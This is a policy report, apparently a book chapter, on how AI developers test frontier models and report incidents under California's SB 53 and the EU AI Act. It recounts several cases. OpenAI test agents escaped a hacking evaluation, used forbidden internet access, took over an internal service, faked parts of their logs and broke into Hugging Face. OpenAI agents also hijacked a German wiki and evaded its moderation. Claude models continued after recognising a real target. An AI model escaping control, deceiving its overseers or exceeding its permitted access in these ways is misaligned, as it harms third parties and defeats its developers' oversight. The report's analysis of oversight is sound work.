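The dispute over Google was about when a model has changed enough to need new tests. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. Gallagher reports that the update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Version 3.0 of the framework was the latest listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve companies'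 policies.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google said it had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited the evaluation of its predecessor.

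The evidence for this is mostly timing and is not conclusive. But Google's first answer would not settle the matter even if it was accurate, because the promise depends on how much performance improved, and a mode can improve a lot while the underlying model stays the same.

In Google's favour, the puzzles do not test dangerous abilities, so a higher score is a reason to check for such abilities but only weak evidence that the update had any. If Google had already tested Gemini 3 Pro with generous time to reason, and the results were far below its thresholds, those tests might well have been enough for the update too. The second answer suggests that Google did check, but it gave the public a conclusion without the tests or scores behind it.

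How Google classified the update also mattered legally. SB 53 required a transparency report on 12 February if Deep Think ran on a new model, but Google did not have to publish one if the update was a minor change to an old model. Google decided this itself, and there is no public sign that the law affected the launch.

### What a positive finding cost Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's old policy, said that the company would have had to slow down if a model had crossed certain thresholds, which would have been commercially devastating while competitors kept building. Gallagher quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky also said he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

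He was explaining why Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, so he had reason to emphasise the pressure. He also had reason to defend his colleagues' decisions. But such pressure is uncomfortable for a company to admit, and he was well placed to see it.

Such pressure can affect results without anyone cheating. Whether a model has crossed a threshold often depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities and how much doubt they would accept. For instance, Anthropic disclosed in its 2024 review that its tests had left out some techniques, which would tend to make a model look safer than it is. There is no evidence that commercial pressure caused the lapse, but someone hoping for a low score would have had less reason to notice it.

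Companies seem to find it easier to report a dangerous ability when doing so places less of a burden on them. OpenAI had safeguards ready for dangerous cybersecurity ability but not for long-range autonomy, and it assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had the first ability but did not assume that it had the second. This case fits Karnofsky's description, but it proves little on its own, since the evidence on the two abilities also differed.

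Anthropic relieved the pressure by dropping the general duty to pause, and the latest version of its policy, 3.4, has not restored it. Its staff can probably report dangerous abilities more freely now, but their reports have weaker consequences. Anthropic could instead have kept the duty and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard these policies once they became inconvenient. According to Gallagher's summary of their reasoning, the investors and computing suppliers who fund training runs costing billions will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company that starts out with safety as its aim comes under pressure to maximise profit. Anthropic stressed competitors rather than investors in its explanation, but the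 two pressures are hard to separate because investors care about losing ground to competitors.

### How the written frameworks compare

xAI's limit was unusual in being precise enough for an outsider to see when the company had exceeded it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined how much the frameworks of twelve companies commit them to. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards and security, for example) and governance, and each of these areas counts for a quarter of the total.

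The researchers scored every criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed the results for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

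| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

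Anthropic had the highest overall score, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, as the bottom row of the table shows. That is three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use.

The companies were weakest at analysing risks, which includes setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its threshold relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed. Plans for loss of control mostly described research the companies hoped to do.

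Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the August version left those thresholds out. By then, Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

The study assesses companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with careful internal practices but a brief framework would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises would score well. The criteria also reward having a threshold even if it is too lax, so a 50 percent limit on lying can earn credit that a stricter but vaguer policy would not. The researchers call their standard aspirational, and AI companies have had far less time to develop such practices than airlines or nuclear plants. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI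 helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which considers wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Several of Stelling and colleagues' scores are out of date, because they assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and xAI has since replaced its framework. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers more than the frameworks but found some of the same gaps.

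### Who should choose the metrics

The case for letting developers choose the tests is that they know their models best, can examine them before release with the safeguards off, and can replace a test when it stops being useful. A legislature would struggle to replace tests as quickly. If California had written the original MASK into law in 2025, the state might now require a test that counts role-play as lying.

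Developers also find some of their own mistakes. While preparing the card for Grok 4.1, xAI discovered and disclosed that its earlier cards had reported refusal rates only for English prompts, although the test covers several languages. Because the test was internal, outsiders had little chance of finding the error first.

These advantages are good reasons to let a company design and run tests, but much weaker reasons to let it decide how much risk is acceptable or excuse a failure once it knows the score. It took no special knowledge of Grok to see that its score of 71.9 was above the threshold of 50. How much risk of catastrophe the public should tolerate is partly a political question, and a developer has a conflict of interest in deciding it because it profits from a release while other people bear most of the potential harm.

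Gallagher points to a proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would define the outcomes it wants, and private regulators that it licenses and oversees would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them. Specialists would still be in charge of the tests, but the companies would no longer set the goals. Licensing would have to be strict, because a company free to choose its regulator would have a reason to choose a lenient one. In March 2026 the White House instead recommended that Congress override state AI laws without creating federal requirements for safety frameworks or minimum standards.

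Outside standards also have drawbacks. Once every company must pass the same published test, developers can train their models to do well on it without making them safer. Standard-setters without access to unreleased models would also learn about new abilities late.

A smaller reform would leave the choice of test with the company. The law could require a developer to name the test, the grading method, the pass mark and any exemptions before it knows a model's score. It could also require the developer to publish results under both the old and the new grading whenever it switches. Under such a rule, xAI could still have corrected MASK's treatment of role-play, and it could have exempted coding models from the limit by saying so before testing one.

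## Who decides what must be reported: the escaped test agents of July 2026

A developer that runs its own tests is usually the first to know when one goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the intrusion. Since January, SB 53 had required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California, but the state's emergency office judged that OpenAI did not have to report this one.

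### How the intrusion came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. The models worked as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks without supervision. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) identified two kinds of model that were looking for the answers to the test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released.

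Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says in its later technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its research systems. A day later they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

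| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to a hacking test; they advise that it does not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
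| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own tests and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed report, and OpenAI adds to its first statement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

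OpenAI disclosed what had happened in stages. In its first statement, it did not mention any earlier alerts and called the unreleased model "pre-release". It corrected this a week later in a seven-point update, explaining that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) noted that the update was much shorter than the 23-page report Hugging Face published alongside it. OpenAI described the warning signs from May, June and early July in its August report, five weeks after the first statement.

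OpenAI went public about a day after connecting its test agents to the breach at Hugging Face, far sooner than the 15 days SB 53 allows for a reportable incident. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and its investigators had found a trace of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, so its speed is weak evidence of what it would do if no outsider had noticed.

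### Applying California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury. The July 2026 case does not fit this description, because the models were the intruders and there is no report that anyone was hurt.

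Another is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The event fits two of the forms such a risk can take, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control. But it appears to fall short of the required scale, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Stolen code and data could count towards the total, because property includes intangible property, but nothing made public suggests losses near $1 billion. The scale is part of what makes a risk catastrophic under the law, so the more natural reading is that the risk has not materialised until the damage is that large, though one could argue that any harm is enough once a risk of the right kind has come true.

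The law also covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, but it does not define loss of control. When legislators raised the subject in August, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said that the term has technical and legal meanings and that he could not yet classify the event. The classification made no difference to reporting, because nobody had been injured. Under this clause, if a model escaped and copied confidential files from a hundred companies, its developer would not have to report it if nobody was hurt.

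The remaining clause is the only one that does not require harm. It applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Several facts support applying this clause to the event:

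- The agents got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, adds that they faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the outside researchers' report.
- OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. It had not designed it to find out whether models would deceive OpenAI, and it described their actions as unintended.
- Some of the earlier misconduct, including the first use of the message board, took place during training, outside any evaluation.

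California's AI law excludes safety evaluations only in its clause on deception, and only if they are designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's test of hacking skill does not obviously qualify. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

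There are also good arguments against applying it. Much of what the agents did was exploit software flaws, which is not the same as deceiving a developer. A prosecutor would have to show that the false log entries were aimed at OpenAI's controls or monitoring. It is also debatable whether the event demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", but the models were running without their usual protections. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is less reassuring about models that only OpenAI's researchers use, because they may not run with those protections.

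It is also unclear whether the research model met SB 53's computing threshold. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train the model, although it describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public facts, the clause on deception may well have applied, and the state needed to give a reasoned answer on whether it did.

### What the state concluded and how it knew

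Two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), includes testimony from Jonathan Snow, who oversees homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services. That office receives reports under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's online portal. Snow did not answer directly, but said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI event had not met the law's threshold.

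Bauer-Kahan then listed the conditions as she understood them: the computing and revenue thresholds, and either 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Neither she nor Snow mentioned the clause on deception in this exchange. The office may have analysed that clause privately, but its public explanation covered only the conditions that the event most clearly failed to meet.

Snow acknowledged that the state's knowledge of these incidents came from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation". This applied to Anthropic's and Meta's incidents as well as OpenAI's. KQED reported that OpenAI had told Bloomberg it was in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials may have known more than the public. But SB 53 had not entitled California to any of this information. The law has no equivalent of the European Commission's formal requests for information,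 and California's Attorney General had to open an investigation, and later sue, to pursue the matter.

Snow testified that the state's cybersecurity centre was also still writing procedures for responding to any reported incident, seven months after the law took effect. After the July incidents, the centre had briefed developers on their reporting duties.

Bauer-Kahan thought that OpenAI's voluntary account would probably be more useful to the state than anything it would receive under SB 53. The voluntary account is more detailed. The required report consists of a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, while OpenAI's technical report runs to more than 30 pages. Even a mandatory report would not have informed the public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The emergency office only has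 to publish an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The advantage of a reporting duty is that a company can't decide to say nothing about an event the duty covers.

The office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, such as the theft of an AI company's payroll records, which would teach the state nothing about the risks of AI. But an AI model carried out the attack on Hugging Face itself. The legislature explained in SB 53 that it wanted timely reports so that the government could respond when dangerous new abilities appeared. Such abilities usually appear before they cause any deaths, so a definition that mostly requires deaths or injuries serves this purpose badly.

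The legislature narrowed the definition during negotiations. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists among the concessions to opponents a change limiting some categories of incident to events that "actually result in harm". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Wiener has an interest in defending SB 1047 and was running for Congress at the time, but the committee's analysis supports the narrower claim that SB 53 covered less by the time it passed.

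### Triage inside OpenAI

Before a company's lawyers can decide whether the statute requires it to report an event, someone has to notice the event, see that it matters and pass it on. At OpenAI, several groups of employees saw parts of the problem before the Hugging Face intrusion, but none of them treated it as an escape in progress.

In late May, an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board or understand its significance. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test and learned that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They removed login details the agents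 had used, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed two days later, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

These decisions look worse now than they probably did then, because someone who responds to an alert during a hacking test expects to see hacking. In July the security staff did useful work in repairing a damaged service, but they did not ask why the models had attacked it. OpenAI says such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and can require experts from several teams. No public evidence shows that anyone played down the warnings to avoid a report to the state, and under SB 53's definition a report was probably not required anyway.

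Triage would matter just as much under a broader law. If SB 53 had covered serious escape attempts even when they caused no harm, a 15-day reporting period that began on 27 June would have ended on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. If the period had begun in late May, the state would have heard by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the intrusion. But the period begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and the law does not specify whose knowledge counts. OpenAI could have argued that its staff had discovered only odd behaviour in a test. A company with poor triage therefore gets more time to report than one whose staff recognise a danger immediately.

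OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a test. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and page staff about severe problems at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, doubt on 27 June would have been a reason to stop the test. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

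The new procedures also specify who decides whether to isolate a system or notify the people affected. OpenAI's published list of such decisions does not include reporting to a regulator. The list gives only examples, so the company may handle legal reports elsewhere, but it is unclear from the list when an engineer's alert reaches someone who knows SB 53.

The public account of who knew what comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have not checked it. Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers the models' conduct between 26 June and 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to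 investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. OpenAI's own documents differ slightly. It concluded in its blog post of 26 August that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, and in its technical report of the same day that they "could have".

### What Anthropic found in its old test runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, but Anthropic had missed the earliest incidents, which dated from April, for about three months.

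Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It had not yet managed to reach one of the three organisations. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

The cause was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left a connection open. The models came across real systems and, for the most part, took them for part of the exercise. In the most serious case they reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. (An Anthropic employee, Kyla Guru, told the California hearing that no customer data was affected, perhaps meaning data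 of Anthropic's own customers.)

Anthropic regards the incidents as more an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The open connection supports this view. But in all four runs that affected the company with the database, the model eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on. Anthropic's newest model stopped on its own after realising that it had broken into a real system. The company acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show a trend.

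None of the incidents appears to have been reportable under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models had not deceived Anthropic to escape. Guru also told the committees that one of the models was not a frontier model, and suggested reconsidering how much computing power should bring a model under the law. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

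Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of openness than OpenAI's in July, because the two victims Anthropic had reached knew nothing of the incidents and could not have exposed them. But the timing was favourable, since OpenAI had already taken most of the criticism, and Anthropic listed the ways in which its own incidents were less alarming. Anthropic's review might not have happened without OpenAI's publication, and OpenAI published after Hugging Face had announced the breach. If OpenAI had instead reported confidentially to California, Anthropic would not have had the same prompt unless the state had warned other developers.

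### The German wiki that OpenAI did not mention

A case that came to light in September suggests that voluntary disclosure can leave incidents out. Reuters reported that a large group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board. OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which relied on new outside research and two people familiar with the matter. The agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to the site, a small wiki for programmers, over three months and evaded its moderation, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026).

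OpenAI first said it could not comment meaningfully on research it had not seen (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks*, 2026). It later acknowledged the event and called it a misalignment incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, described the case as closely parallel to the Hugging Face intrusion and reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose it.

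There appears to be no first-hand account of why OpenAI kept quiet. It may have judged disclosure unnecessary or still been investigating. Reuters found that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at the episode, according to a summary in The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged them.

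In its blog post of 26 August, OpenAI wrote in general terms that agents had left notes in outside systems during training and that other agents had found the notes and begun to collaborate. It illustrated this with an example it called hypothetical. If Reuters is right about when officials learned of the wiki, OpenAI probably had a real example by then. The post did not mention that agents had behaved this way for months on someone else's website.

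SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report. Nobody was injured, the damage was small, and evading a wiki's moderator is not deceiving the developer. "Misalignment incident" is OpenAI's own term and has no legal effect in California. The company could therefore disclose the episode, delay or stay silent without breaking the incident rule. (The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applied to whatever it did say.)

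### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It was the first major developer to do so, according to The Next Web. It wanted the law to set stronger cybersecurity rules and to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company defines such incidents as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

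That definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably Anthropic's most serious incident. It would be hard to apply to the German wiki, since publicly visible edits need not expose anything confidential. It would also seem to exclude agents' control of OpenAI's internal service in early July, unless officials treated this as a sign that the agents could attack a third party next. The request as reported was for a duty to monitor, not a duty to report, so a developer could find an escape attempt and still have no obligation to tell the state. To close the gap that the July events exposed, California would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

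One objection to the request was that it would burden OpenAI's competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems. Kimura argued that the cost of extra staff, technology and internal committees would slow smaller developers and create a "moat" around established ones, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage teams often could not.

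Most of SB 53's duties fall on large developers, and a monitoring rule limited to them would not reach a start-up, so Kimura's objection is stronger if the rule later extends to smaller companies. In either case, the amendment would oblige OpenAI's rivals to pay for something OpenAI had already begun to build. By late August, OpenAI required monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This head start gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want the rule, but it also shows that at least one developer considers the rule practical.

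The legislature had not changed the definition by early September, when Newsom's office answered criticism by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Snow had said in August that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if they needed to change. The law's update procedure is narrower than these statements suggest. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The department has no such duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, and changing that definition would take a new bill.

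## What a regulator can demand: the EU AI Office's information requests

The European Commission can demand information from AI developers, whereas California's emergency office relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose about their escaped agents. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, gained this power on 2 August 2026 and first used it later that month. It judges most large developers' answers against the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice.

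### What the Code asks of a company's organisation

SB 53 lets a developer organise its safety work as it likes, as long as it describes the arrangement. The Code's chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires each company to assign four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that will normally be enough for each one.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement that will normally be enough |
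|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, with managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work and checking it, including by assessing risks | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
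| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the risk work is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The separation between the second and third rows matters most. Boeing's representatives worked for managers who had to deliver an aircraft, whereas under the Code the executive who monitors risk should not also be responsible for shipping a product. But that executive may still report to a chief executive who is, and the Code doesn't give anyone in the table a veto over a release.

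Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the board must oversee this. The chapter doesn't set minimum amounts. It requires a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These are examples, so a company can comply without running a survey.

The rules on testing are more concrete. Evaluators should have a relevant doctorate, three years' experience in the field, or something equivalent. They must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering help to fix bugs that would make the model seem less capable than it is. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A safety team under pressure to finish in a week could cite that figure.

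Independent outsiders must test the model too, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the new model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher on relevant benchmarks. The same applies if the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company judges whether an exception applies, but it has to justify the decision to the AI Office. California only requires a developer to say to what extent outsiders were involved.

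That justification goes into a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day of release. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim version and finish the report within 15 business days. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how it decided to proceed. It includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Only national security laws justify redactions. For its most capable models, a company generally must update the report every six months.

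The samples let officials check whether the company's public system card is fair, provided the AI Office has people with the time and skill to read them.

### What the Code leaves blank

The Code requires companies to set risk tiers but does not specify where. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) marks which of its passages derive from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from neither. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe the draft's example tiers or their safeguards.

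| Subject | What the Code requires | What METR filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during development | Light tests at points that the company chooses and justifies | Among other points, each doubling of effective computing power and before new teams get access; METR left the justification for the company to write |
| Risk tiers for cyberattacks | Measurable tiers based on ability, including one the model has not reached | A model that succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take a typical expert eight hours |
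| Safeguards at that tier | A general description of what the company would need | Security that keeps most attackers from stealing the model, and identity checks on customers who want its advanced hacking abilities |

A company could replace METR's eight hours with 40 and still have a measurable tier. It would have to justify the choice, and the Code requires the framework to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. The AI Office therefore has grounds to object to a lax tier, but only after the company has adopted it, because the Office does not approve frameworks in advance.

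The Code commits companies to stopping more firmly than OpenAI's public compliance framework does. A company that signs it promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, though the company still decides what is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". That seems right about procedure, but the chapter is much less specific about how much risk is too much.

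*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. Microsoft is also on the Commission's list, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). GPAI Safeguards, an unofficial guide, reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter and that Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

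The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, which would leave the AI Office with fewer staff for each one.

### From questions to fines

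The Commission's powers begin with a request for information. The European Commission's official text, *Article 91*, lets officials ask for the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and for any other information they need to assess whether the developer complies. They must state the purpose of the request, the deadline and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

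The AI Office can test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's answers are not enough or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. Article 92 of the AI Act lets officials request access to the model, including its source code, after consulting a board of member states. This power could end developers' near-monopoly on measuring their models in Europe. California has no comparable power under SB 53.

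Before August, the Commission depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to an agreement on access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it has no law to enforce.

After an evaluation, Christoph explains, the Commission can order a developer to comply or to add safeguards, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission may make these binding and close the matter in return. A promise to stop under certain conditions, which OpenAI and Anthropic have left out of their binding documents, could become enforceable this way.

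Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could owe $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Mondaq reports that the 3 percent limit also applies to a company that ignores a request for information. Christoph, writing before the powers took effect, puts the limit for ignoring a request at 1 percent.

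On its help page for the Act, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says that formal powers are for cases where talks are not sufficient. Staffing may also limit its use of these powers. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

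### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq, but Mätzler gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model developers in the EU, so he may have seen the letters.

In one set of requests, about safety, the AI Office asked developers how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how they use outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal talks. Several news reports merged the two sets, which made it sound as if the AI Office had questioned 30 companies about safety.

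Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". The AI Office also supervises some AI products, and according to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about those. Under Article 91, however, developers of general-purpose models must supply the information the Commission requests.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic, and Arab48 reported that Chinese companies had also received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the OpenAI and Anthropic requests with the summer's hacking incidents. Citing the Euronews report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged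 insufficient.

This rests on one outlet's reporting, and what the documents lacked is not public. If the report is accurate, it is relevant to a debate in California, where the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee thought the state would learn more from OpenAI's voluntary account than from a mandatory report. The company chooses what a voluntary account covers, so even a long one can leave out what a regulator needs.

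On 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had also informed them privately before disclosing the incidents, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, so it must have contacted the Commission almost immediately. Anthropic went public at least six days after identifying its incidents.

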